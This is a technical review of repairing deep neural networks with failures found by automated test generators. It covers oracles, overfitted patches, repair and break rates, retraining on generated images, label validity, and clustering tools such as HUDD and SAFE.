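# Repairing deep neural networks using failures found by automated testing

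## What it means to repair a neural network

Repairing a neural network means changing a trained network so that it gives correct outputs on inputs it used to get wrong. Most of the work comes from software engineering, as does much of the vocabulary (testing, faults, patches, regressions). *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found 36 methods in the literature, 72% of them from software engineering or formal methods venues. The 16 methods it tested all target image classification, so most of what researchers know about repair concerns that task.

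### From a trained network to a list of failures

A deep neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer and passes the result to the next. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that scales the value passing along it. Once the layout of the layers is fixed, the weights determine the output for every possible input, so the network can be written as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the set of all weights. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

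Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training begins with a set of examples whose correct labels are known, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far the network's output is from the label. The aim is to make the average loss small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is an example and y_i is its label. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes every weight slightly in its direction, and repeats. Because L is an average, a network can reach a low loss and still get some rare kind of image wrong every time.

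Developers normally check a network on labelled examples that they kept out of training. But labels are expensive, and a test set of ordinary examples contains few unusual ones. A test generator automatically produces new inputs intended to make the network fail. It needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. A generated image may have no human label to compare the output against.

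*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement between networks trained for the same task as its oracle. It started from an image that all the networks classified alike and altered it step by step, lowering one network's score for the agreed class while keeping the others' scores high. The calculation resembles training, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. Once the networks gave different answers, the tool kept the image as a test. On average it found such an image within a second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. However, disagreement does not show which network is wrong, and the method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

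An oracle can also be a metamorphic relation, a rule that certain changes to the input should not change the output. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(x) can still check a program that computes it, because sin(x + 2π) must equal sin(x). *DeepTest* (2017) applies the idea to steering angles, which should hardly change when the same scene appears in different weather or slightly blurred. Requiring exactly the same angle would flag many harmless variations, while a loose rule would miss real errors. *DeepTest* therefore accepts an angle if its squared deviation from the reference angle is at most λ times the network's mean squared error on the unmodified images. The tester chooses λ, and a different choice gives a different list of failures from the same network, so failure counts used to measure a tool's success depend partly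 on such choices.

A failure, then, is an input on which the oracle judges the output wrong. Testing and repair together form a cycle:

1. The generator produces inputs and the oracle picks out the failures.
2. The developer, or the oracle if it can, supplies the right answer for each.
3. A repair method receives some of the failures, usually along with inputs that the network already handles correctly. Together these make up the repair set.
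4. The method returns a changed network, and the generator goes to work on that.

A network has to be tested again after a repair because its new weights can make it fail on inputs it previously handled correctly. Each such input is called a regression.

### Why a wrong answer is not quite a bug

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cites the standard engineering definition of a software fault, a static defect in the software. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the faulty line, explain why it is wrong and rewrite it. A neural network's misclassification can't be traced to a line of code in this way, and the same paper notes that it may not indicate a bug at all, because a statistical model cannot guarantee 100% accuracy. A network can also misbehave when the code that builds it has no bugs. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) gives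 badly chosen training settings and unrepresentative training data as examples of other causes.

Anyone who uses a classifier with 90% accuracy expects one answer in ten to be wrong, so it is unclear whether there is anything to repair. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), who introduced *Arachne*, a method that searches for new values for a few weights, ask whether a network that misbehaves contains a fault at all. They leave the question open, calling the kind of errors they target "anticipated" and keeping the word "fault" for convenience. A natural misclassification has no known location in the network, so they had to corrupt a weight on purpose to check whether their method could find a responsible one. Fault localization in a network therefore means choosing weights or neurons to change because they seem responsible, with no guarantee that changing them will help.

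Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) write in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, a study from the technology company Fujitsu, that many customers are not IT experts and may expect the same of a neural network as of conventional software, including updates that don't break anything.

Some faults do have a specific location, in the program that trains the network. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) list sixteen types, including a wrong learning rate (the size of each training step), a wrong loss function and a missing layer. AutoTrainer, one of the tools they tested, monitors training for known symptoms, such as gradients that shrink towards zero, and tries standard fixes one after another until the symptom disappears. Because AutoTrainer repairs the training program, You et al. left it out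 of their comparison of model repair tools. They define model repair as starting with a trained network and a set of its wrong predictions, and returning a changed network that is meant to get those predictions right.

That definition covers a wide range of methods. Some retrain every weight on extra or reselected data. Others produce a weight patch, which gives new values to a small chosen set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *RepTran* (2026) brings repair to Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It treats full retraining and repair as complementary. Retraining suits a developer who has time and data and wants a better network overall, while repair allows more controlled improvements when time and data are limited.

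The definition also has a gap, because it covers only the listed failures. A lookup table would satisfy it. The repaired system would store the failing images with their correct labels, answer from the table when given one of them, and run the old network on everything else. This would fix every listed failure and break nothing, but the system would still fail on the next image of the same kind. Nobody proposes such a repair, but a method that fits a large network closely to a few dozen images may produce something similar.

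### Where the worry about overfitting comes from

Researchers had already met this problem when repairing ordinary code. Automated program repair tools take a program that fails at least one of its tests and look for an edit that makes all the tests pass. GenProg, the best known of the early tools, creates variants of the program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program, then keeps the variants that pass more tests and recombines them. For years, many researchers evaluated patches with the same tests that had guided the search.

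In 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, tested whether patches that pass the tests given to a repair tool also pass independent tests. It used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification, and the researchers generated the other, mostly with the automatic tool KLEE, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, were given only the instructor's tests. GenProg found a patch that passed all of those tests for 59.9% of the 778 programs it tried, and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. On the other suite, the median patch from either tool passed 75.0% of the tests (the means were 68.7% and 72.1%). When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more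 likely to break behaviour than to fix it.

These were beginners' exercises of a couple of dozen lines, and the students also overfitted to the tests, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. When the researchers swapped the suites and had the tools repair programs using the automatically generated tests, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests than the original patches had done on the generated ones. This result bears more directly on neural networks, because repair from automated testing starts from generated inputs by design.

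Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied larger, real programs and found worse results. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives correct outputs on every test input, and correct only if it removes the defect. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches was plausible, because some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program exited without an error code, without checking its output. In the terms used above, the oracle was too weak. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, which made the failing test pass by removing the code it exercised. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg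 on the same defects, it produced no patches.

Overfitting occurs in tools that search for patches by trial and error. Le, Thung and colleagues later found it in semantics-based repair as well, where a tool analyses the program's logic and constructs a patch from it.

Networks differ from programs in ways that make repair easier in one respect and riskier in another. When a program has a single failing test, a search for a fix has almost no guidance, because the score stays flat until the test passes. A network's loss changes gradually, and Sohn and colleagues point out that a search over weights can use it as continuous guidance. However, a single weight may contribute to the output on nearly every input, whereas a line of code often runs only in certain cases, so a careless change to a weight has more chances to do damage.

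### Repair rate and break rate

Two numbers capture most of this. Write f for the original network and f′ for the repaired one. Let F be a set of inputs that f gets wrong and P the set of inputs that f gets right. In the form that Sohn and colleagues use,

$$\text{repair rate}(F) = \frac{|\{x \in F : f'(x)\ \text{is right}\}|}{|F|}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{x \in P : f'(x)\ \text{is wrong}\}|}{|P|}$$

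The repair rate depends on which failures are in F. If F is the repair set, the rate measures how well the method fixed the failures it was given. If F contains held-out failures, which are failures of the original network that were not used in the repair, the rate measures how well the repair generalizes. A repair that fixes 90% of the repair set and 10% of held-out failures of the same kind is overfitted. The lookup table would fix 100% of the repair set and 0% of the held-out failures.

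Published rates need careful reading because their denominators vary. You and colleagues report a "negative flip rate", which counts the same regressions as the break rate but divides by all test inputs. Their printed formula for the repair rate also divides by all test inputs, but they report repair rates above 20% for a digit classifier that was wrong on only 2.1% of its test inputs, so those rates must instead be shares of the failures.

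An example shows how the two rates interact. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs right, an accuracy of 90.0%. Among its 1,000 failures, a developer targets 100 of one kind, say cats that the network labels as dogs. The repair fixes 60 of them and breaks 1% of the 9,000 inputs that were right, which is 90. If the other 900 failures stay wrong, the repaired network gets

$$9{,}000 + 60 - 90 = 8{,}970$$

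inputs right, and accuracy falls to 89.7%. A repair rate of 60% with a break rate of 1% sounds like a success, but 1% of a large set outweighs 60% of a small one. To leave accuracy where it was, the break rate could not have exceeded 60/9,000, or about 0.67%. The more accurate the network and the narrower the target, the less damage a repair can afford.

A repair that fixes 60 images and breaks 90 may still be worth making, because accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a stop sign read as a 60 km/h speed limit, which is more dangerous than a mistake about parking. Accuracy on a test set also counts every input once, although some inputs are far more common in use than others. A network's operational distribution describes how often it receives each input in use. If the 60 repaired images are common in that distribution and the 90 broken ones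 are rare, the repair raises accuracy in use even though it lowers accuracy on the test set.

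## Retraining on generated inputs

The simplest way to use a list of failures is to add them to the training data and train again. A developer who does this doesn't need to know which weights are responsible, because training adjusts all of them. If the original training set has n examples and the developer adds m generated ones, training now tries to lower

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_j; w),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\right)$$

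where x̃_j is a generated input and ỹ_j is the label attached to it. The two sums have the same form, so the algorithm treats a generated image exactly like a photograph that a person has labelled. It will fit a wrong label or a meaningless picture as readily as a good example.

The developer generates inputs that make the network fail, labels them, discards those that make no sense, mixes the rest with the original data, retrains the network, and measures the result. A problem at any of these steps can spoil the repair.

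### Generating the failures

Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that test generators differ in what they alter. DeepXplore and a similar tool, DLFuzz, change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network trained to produce new images resembling a dataset. The model builds each image from a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and small changes inside the model can reshape the whole object. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a set of curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

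Pixel changes usually keep the image close to the original, but cameras rarely produce the resulting patterns unless they malfunction. The other tools can change the image more, but they risk turning it into an image of something else.

Many of the failures on a long list may also be nearly the same. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, counted 6,339 errors in three steering networks, and 4,112 of them came from adding fog to the input of a single network. Loosening the tolerance λ from 1 to 10 cuts the count for rain from 6,133 errors to 63. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce large numbers of others that fail for the same reason. Retraining on thousands of near-copies takes as long as retraining on the same number of different failures, but the network probably learns much less.

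### Attaching labels

Most generators copy the label of the image they started from. They change the image a little and assume that the label still holds.

DeepXplore can do without labelled images, because it tests several networks at once. Pei and colleagues let the networks vote, and the class that most of them choose becomes the label. This assumes that the majority is more likely to be right. Suppose that three networks each make errors with probability p on a two-class task, independently of one another. They split two against one either because one network is wrong, with probability 3p(1−p)², or because two are wrong, with probability 3p²(1−p). The share of splits in which the majority is wrong is therefore

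$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

When the networks disagree, the vote is exactly as reliable as a single network. An error rate of 1% would give 1% wrong labels, which is tolerable. But DeepXplore picks inputs because they confuse a network, so the error rate may be much higher on them than on ordinary images. It is also doubtful that the networks err independently, because they are often trained on the same data and the search raises the other networks' scores for the original class while lowering the target network's. The vote will therefore usually return whatever class the networks gave the starting image. Pei and colleagues consider it unlikely that independently built networks all make the same mistake, but the vote gives a wrong label if only two of the three do.

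DeepTest labels each frame with the steering angle that the human driver chose, and a copy with added fog, rain or blur keeps that angle. Keeping it is reasonable for weather, but not for changes that alter the geometry of the scene. After a rotation of 30 degrees, for example, the right angle depends on what the new image shows. For simple transformations, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This rule removes false alarms, but it would also remove a transformation that the network always handles badly. They didn't apply it to fog or rain. They checked the 6,339 reported errors by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms, in which the network's steering was safe.

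Wrong labels do more harm here than in ordinary training data, because a failure pulls on the weights much harder than an image the network already gets right. The usual loss for a classifier is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If z_k is the score for class k, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1 \ \text{ for the labelled class}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \ \text{ for every other class}$$

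Suppose a generator starts from an image of a house number 5 and alters it until any person would read it as a 1. The network gives 1 a probability of 95% and 5 only 3%, but the generator records a failure because the seed was labelled 5. Retraining on the altered image then raises the score for 5 with a strength of 0.97 and lowers the score for 1 with a strength of 0.95. An ordinary image that the network already assigns to the correct class with 95% probability raises that class's score with a strength of only 0.05. The mislabelled image therefore raises the score for its labelled class about 19 times as strongly, and it trains the network to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

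### Discarding invalid images

Unlike a square-root function, which can reject a negative number, an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A valid input can look unrealistic, such as a heavily edited photograph that still clearly shows a dog.

The study ran five generators on three tasks of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, always starting from the same class, "5" for digits and "pizza" for photographs. The study recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform. Two of them classified each image or marked it as invalid, and the study excluded images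 on which they disagreed. In the table, the first number is the percentage of images that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of those that kept the label of the starting image.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
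| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

Most of the generated images are valid, but incorrect labels are a bigger problem. On house numbers, only 38% of valid images still matched their label on average. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5, so only about 8% of its images were real failures with the correct label. A developer who retrained on the whole batch would be training mainly on errors.

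The study used one starting class per task, and the ImageNet columns are based on 20 images per tool, so the individual percentages are rough. The house-number results may be too favorable, because the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of those images and the study dropped the ambiguous rest, which would normally end up in the training set.

Checking every image by hand defeats the purpose of automation, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a network to compress and reconstruct the original training images. If the network reconstructs a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images overall, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. DeepXplore often lightens the black background of a digit, and of the 75 such digits that people found valid,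 DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. This is a serious fault for repair, because the network most needs images that are unusual but readable. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including Sinvad pictures that people saw as incoherent patches.

Unlike a mislabelled image, an unrecognizable one has no correct label, so the network can only lower its loss on it by linking some accidental pattern to the label it was given. This wastes training and, at worst, teaches the network to assign high confidence to noise.

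### Mixing and training

Developers keep the original data in the mixture because otherwise nothing in the loss preserves the old answers (the next section covers methods that train without the full set). The generated share can be tiny. Pei and colleagues added 100 images to 60,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Such a small addition can still matter because each failure pulls much harder than an image the network already classifies correctly. If the network gives the right class 99% probability on each original image, the 60,000 originals have a combined pull of 60,000 × 0.01 = 600. A hundred failures with a pull of 0.97 each add 97, so about 0.2% of the data supplies about one seventh of the total pull, at least at the start of retraining.

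Training can continue from the existing weights or restart from random ones. Continuing takes much less computing time. Pei and colleagues estimate that training VGG-16, a large image classifier, from scratch can take seven days on one graphics processor. Restarting also produces a network that makes different mistakes, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

Continuing to train a network, even with a small change to its training set, can also change answers that nobody meant to change. Pei and colleagues trained slightly different versions of a small digit classifier and used DeepXplore to look for images on which the versions disagreed. When the training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, DeepXplore found such an image after 616 steps on average. Their retraining experiment also changed the training set by 100 images. A disagreement on a generated image doesn't show which version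 is right.

### The experiments of 2017

Pei and colleagues retrained three small networks that classify digits, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. They added 100 DeepXplore images, labelled by vote, to the training data and trained for five epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they did the same with randomly selected images and with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than the alternatives.

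That three-point advantage is puzzling because the three networks already classified between 98.3% and 99.0% of MNIST's test images correctly, which leaves at most 1.7 points to gain. Either the alternatives lowered accuracy on those images, or the comparison used harder images or weaker starting networks.

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, one of their steering networks. They added fog and rain to the frames of a recorded drive and combined a random 66% of the resulting images with the original training set. They tested the network on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames. With steering angles scaled to between −1 and 1, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered frames.

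A network could achieve the fog and rain figures by learning to find the edge of the road in poor visibility, in which case it would also steer better in real fog. It could also achieve them by learning to ignore what this particular image filter does to the pixels, in which case real fog would confuse it as much as before. The test images went through the same filter as the training images, so the score would be the same either way. Telling the two apart requires testing on real fog, or at least fog from a different generator, which a later section discusses.

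The random split causes a second problem, because all the frames come from one recording and consecutive frames show almost the same stretch of road. With 66% of the frames used for training, about 88% of test frames (1 − 0.34²) should have at least one of their two neighbours in the training set. The network could score well by memorising what the driver did at that spot. This weakens the evidence from even the small gain on unaltered frames, because the retrained network was trained on foggy and rainy copies of the same road.

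Starting with a weak network can also inflate the apparent gain from retraining. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) studied how to select useful images from an existing pool, without generating any, and retrained networks on 300 selected test images. They deliberately undertrained some of the networks to leave room for improvement. Their LeNet-5 gained 9.26 points on MNIST, but it started at 87.85%, whereas Pei and colleagues' LeNet-5 had reached 98.96%. The test set still contained the 300 retraining images, which can account for at most 3 points because they make up 3% of it. Much of the rest may be what any undertrained network gains from more training, so the result is weak evidence of how much retraining would improve a properly trained network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also scored the networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise transformed copies of the test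 set, which they consider fairer, though these include copies of the 300 images. The comparison between selection methods still holds, since the rival methods gained about 7.9 points under the same conditions.

### Scores on real images

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) scored their retrained networks on real photographs and included better controls. Their tool, DESIGNATE, tests segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. A driving simulator supplies a scene and a map of the correct class for each pixel. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns the map into an image resembling a photograph of a European street. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, in which one generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Because the image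 is generated from the map, the map serves as its label. A genetic search varies the position and direction of the simulated car to find images that the tested network segments badly and that differ from those already found.

The label is wrong whenever the GAN leaves out a car that the map contains. To catch this, Attaoui and colleagues compare the tested network's score on the GAN's picture with its score on the simulator's image of the same scene. The network normally does better on the GAN's picture, so if it does much worse, they assume the GAN made a mistake and discard the picture. They chose the cut-off after looking through 1,000 pairs of images. The rule is practical but somewhat circular, since it would also discard a good picture that exposes a real weakness in the network.

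They trained DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, for 100 epochs on its original 2,975 street photographs plus up to 900 generated images, and tested it on 500 other real photographs. The score measures how well the predicted car pixels overlap the true ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of car pixels the network found, FP the number of pixels it wrongly labeled as car, and FN the number of car pixels it missed. A second experiment used images of the surface of Mars, with 16,064 training images and 966 real test images, and averaged the score over all classes. The table gives the median score per test image. The study ran each retraining ten times.

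| Images added to the training data | Streets | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, but 100 more epochs | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| GAN pictures of random scenes | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Street photographs with altered weather (TACTIC) | 0.84 | not run |
| Simulator images found by DESIGNATE's search, no GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Simulator images found by DeepJanus | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
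| DESIGNATE without its diversity goal | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

On street images, DESIGNATE raised the median by 0.08, compared with 0.02 from longer training alone and 0.03 from random GAN images. That leaves about 0.05 for the search, still the largest part of the gain. The benefit is clearest on the worst results. The original network's 5th percentile was 0, meaning it found essentially no car pixels in the right place on at least one photograph in twenty. DESIGNATE raised that figure to 0.34, while every alternative left it at 0. This is good evidence that retraining on generated failures can fix failures on real photographs.

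Attaoui and colleagues conclude that realistic images work better than simulator images. The table supports this for DESIGNATE, where the GAN raised the street score from 0.86 to 0.90, but adding the same GAN to DeepJanus lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.86. They also argue that their images are realistic because retraining on them succeeded, and unrealistic images would have brought little or no improvement. That argument is weak because plain simulator images also improved the street network.

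The TACTIC result shows how bad labels can undermine retraining. The rain and daytime-snow pictures TACTIC generated contained no recognizable cars, but their labels still marked cars. The retrained network did no better than one trained longer on the original data, even though TACTIC had the unfair advantage of altering photographs from the test set itself.

The median can rise while other results get worse. In the Mars experiment, the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69 after retraining with DESIGNATE, so the network must have become worse on some images that it originally handled very well. Longer training on the original data lowered the upper quartile further, to 0.63, so the generated images may not have caused the drop. The street experiment scored only cars, so a network that became worse at finding pedestrians would not have received a lower score.

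Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, asked whether generated images help more than additional real ones. Their tool, ARGUS, encodes an image and a second image from another class as latent vectors, mixes the two, and decodes the result:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{other}}$$

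Here λ is the share taken from the other class (unrelated to DeepTest's λ), and the new image keeps the original's label. They added 1,000 such images, made from the training set, and trained for ten more epochs. In the control, they moved 1,000 random real images from the test set into the training set.

Retraining on generated images raised accuracy more than retraining on real images in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 85.24% to 88.02% at λ = 0.3, compared with 85.72% for the real images. On MNIST it rose from 98.12% to 99.28% at λ = 0.2, compared with 98.21%. On 50 classes of ImageNet the best result was 76.47%, up from 75.52%, compared with 75.79%. Errors fell by a net 62% or so on MNIST, 19% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The benefit was smaller on harder tasks, but ImageNet also had the fewest added images per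 class, at only 20.

Generated images probably helped more than real ones because the network already classifies most random real images correctly. It would misclassify only about 150 of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs and about 19 of 1,000 MNIST digits. A stricter control would have added 1,000 real photographs that the network got wrong. Without that control, the experiment shows only that difficult generated images help more than mostly easy real ones, which is useful where real failures are expensive to collect.

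Some of the labels may be wrong, because ARGUS deliberately moves each image towards another class. Duan and colleagues asked ten students to rate how closely the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images resembled their originals, but not to name the class. The students rated ARGUS's images well above those of rival tools. The improvement on real test images suggests that most of the labels were good enough, even at λ = 0.3.

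A change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of errors retraining fixed and the number it introduced. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a gain of 2.78 percentage points means 278 more correct answers. Retraining could have fixed 278 errors and introduced none, or fixed 600 and introduced 322.

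## Fine-tuning on one kind of failure

The methods in the last section aim to reduce a network's errors overall. A developer may instead want to fix one kind of failure, such as road signs misread in fog, and may have only a few dozen or a few hundred examples of it. The obvious approach is to fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train it from its existing weights, with those examples added to the training data. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on how much emphasis they get in training.

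### Why a few failures make a poor training set

Suppose a developer has n original training images and m failures, and minimises

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_j; w),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

where α sets how much the failures count as a group. Simply mixing 100 failures into 50,000 training images amounts to α = 0.002. Networks usually train on small random batches, and with 128 images to a batch, about 77% of the batches would contain no failure at all. A failure pulls hard on the weights when it does come up, but it comes up only once in about 390 batches, and the updates in between can undo its effect. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *PatchNAS* (2023), call this underfitting: the network keeps to its original training data and neglects the failures.

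Raising α causes the opposite problem. The networks that Fang and colleagues repaired have between 0.77 and 2.48 million weights, far more than they need to memorise 100 images. If most of the failing cat photographs show grass, a network can lower its loss by linking grass to cats. Raising α also reduces the relative weight of the first sum, which protects what the network could already do.

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues measured this damage in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022). They fine-tuned two classifiers, each on half of the test images it had misclassified, with a penalty for large weight changes. This fixed more of the other half than their main alternative did, which was fine-tuning on a cleaned-up training set (described below). But accuracy on the test images that the original network had classified correctly was 6% lower than with the alternative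 on MNIST and 21% lower on CIFAR-10.

A repair can generalize to held-out failures and still do a lot of harm. Suppose a network confuses some cats with dogs and some dogs with cats, and a developer fine-tunes it only on some of these misclassified images. The network could correct all of them, including the held-out ones, by swapping its answers for cats and dogs. It would then misclassify the cats and dogs it used to get right. A high repair rate on held-out failures is therefore little evidence of a good repair unless the break rate is reported too.

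### Grouping failures by cause

One remedy is to collect more examples of the same kind of failure, which first requires identifying the kinds. Failures often share a simple cause. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives the example of a face turned to the left, which hides one eye from a system that detects where a person is looking.

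Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) describe a tool called HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. HUDD groups the images a network gets wrong by how the network processed them. They assume that the network relies on the same neurons when it fails for the same reason.

1. For each failing test image, HUDD computes a heatmap of every layer, a table of numbers showing how much each neuron contributed to the output. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backward through the layers.
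2. For each layer L, it measures how far apart the heatmaps of every two images a and b are:

$$d_L(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(H^L_a[i,j] - H^L_b[i,j]\big)^2}$$

3. It starts with every image in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. It settles on the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
4. It keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

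HUDD sorted 5,371 failures of a gaze-detection network into 16 clusters. An engineer who looked at five images from each cluster would see 1.5% of the failures. Some clusters showed eyes with the pupil barely visible, and others showed gaze angles on the border between two classes. One contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class, so retraining could not fix that cluster until someone added one.

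Fahmy and colleagues compared the image clusters for three networks with the simulator settings used to generate the images. In 57% to 88% of the clusters, depending on the network, the images shared a setting close to a value the researchers had marked as risky.

To repair the network, engineers supply a pool of new, unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each image to the cluster containing the most similar failure and selects the closest matches, about 0.3 images per failure in the cluster. The engineers label only these. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure count as much as common ones. It retrains the network on the selected images and the original training set. HUDD uses the failures to select images but does not add them to the training data.

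The experiments covered six networks, four of them versions of systems under development at the automotive supplier IEE. The table gives test-set accuracy in percent. For random selection, it shows the better of two variants, each of which used as many newly labelled images as HUDD.

| Task | Original | Random selection | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 |
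| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 |

HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but random selection achieved most of that gain. For example, the original head-pose network had trained on six simulated faces and was tested on a seventh. The new pool added two more faces, so almost any selection from it would have helped. Choosing images by cluster instead of at random added between 0.3 and 2.1 points, but the 2.1-point gain, on open and closed eyes, removed about a quarter of the errors that random selection left.

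Even that small advantage may be overstated, because Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on the same test set whose failures had guided the selection. HUDD picked images resembling those failures, which random selection did not use. A fresh test set would show whether the clusters capture causes that recur.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes SAFE, a second tool from the same group, which does not need to look inside the network being tested. SAFE passes each failing image through a copy of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and extracts 512 numbers that summarise the image's visual features. Principal component analysis reduces these to fewer numbers while keeping most of the variation. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups images that lie in dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance becomes a core point,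 and core points close to one another form a cluster. Unlike HUDD's method, which favours round clusters, DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape.

For retraining, SAFE selects the new images closest to the core points. DBSCAN treats isolated images as noise, so it forms no cluster for a kind of failure with too few examples. Ten images of an eye in an unusual position form a cluster only if the algorithm requires ten neighbours or fewer. SAFE also groups images by the features VGG-16 extracts from them, and the repaired network may fail on two images with similar features for different reasons.

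### Finding or making images that resemble the failures

MODE, which Ma, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, also selects new training data, but without grouping the failures by cause. It attaches extra layers to the network and trains them so that it can compare a hidden layer's activity on failures with its activity on correctly classified inputs. It uses this comparison to find the features that cause the errors, then selects new inputs according to those features and retrains the network on them. Fahmy and colleagues consider this computationally demanding, because MODE must repeatedly modify and retrain the network just to choose the data.

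The HUDD paper also reports that HUDD reached 97% on the eyeglasses task, against a published 89% for MODE. MODE's code was not available, so the two figures come from different experiments. Random selection reached 96.7% in HUDD's experiment, so HUDD's clusters can explain very little of the gap between HUDD and MODE.

New images of the right kind may not exist, so *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) makes them by giving ordinary training images the visual style of the failures. It uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the look of another while keeping its content. For example, a clear photograph of a dog can take on the haze of a foggy image that the network got wrong. The result still shows a dog, so it keeps the training image's label.

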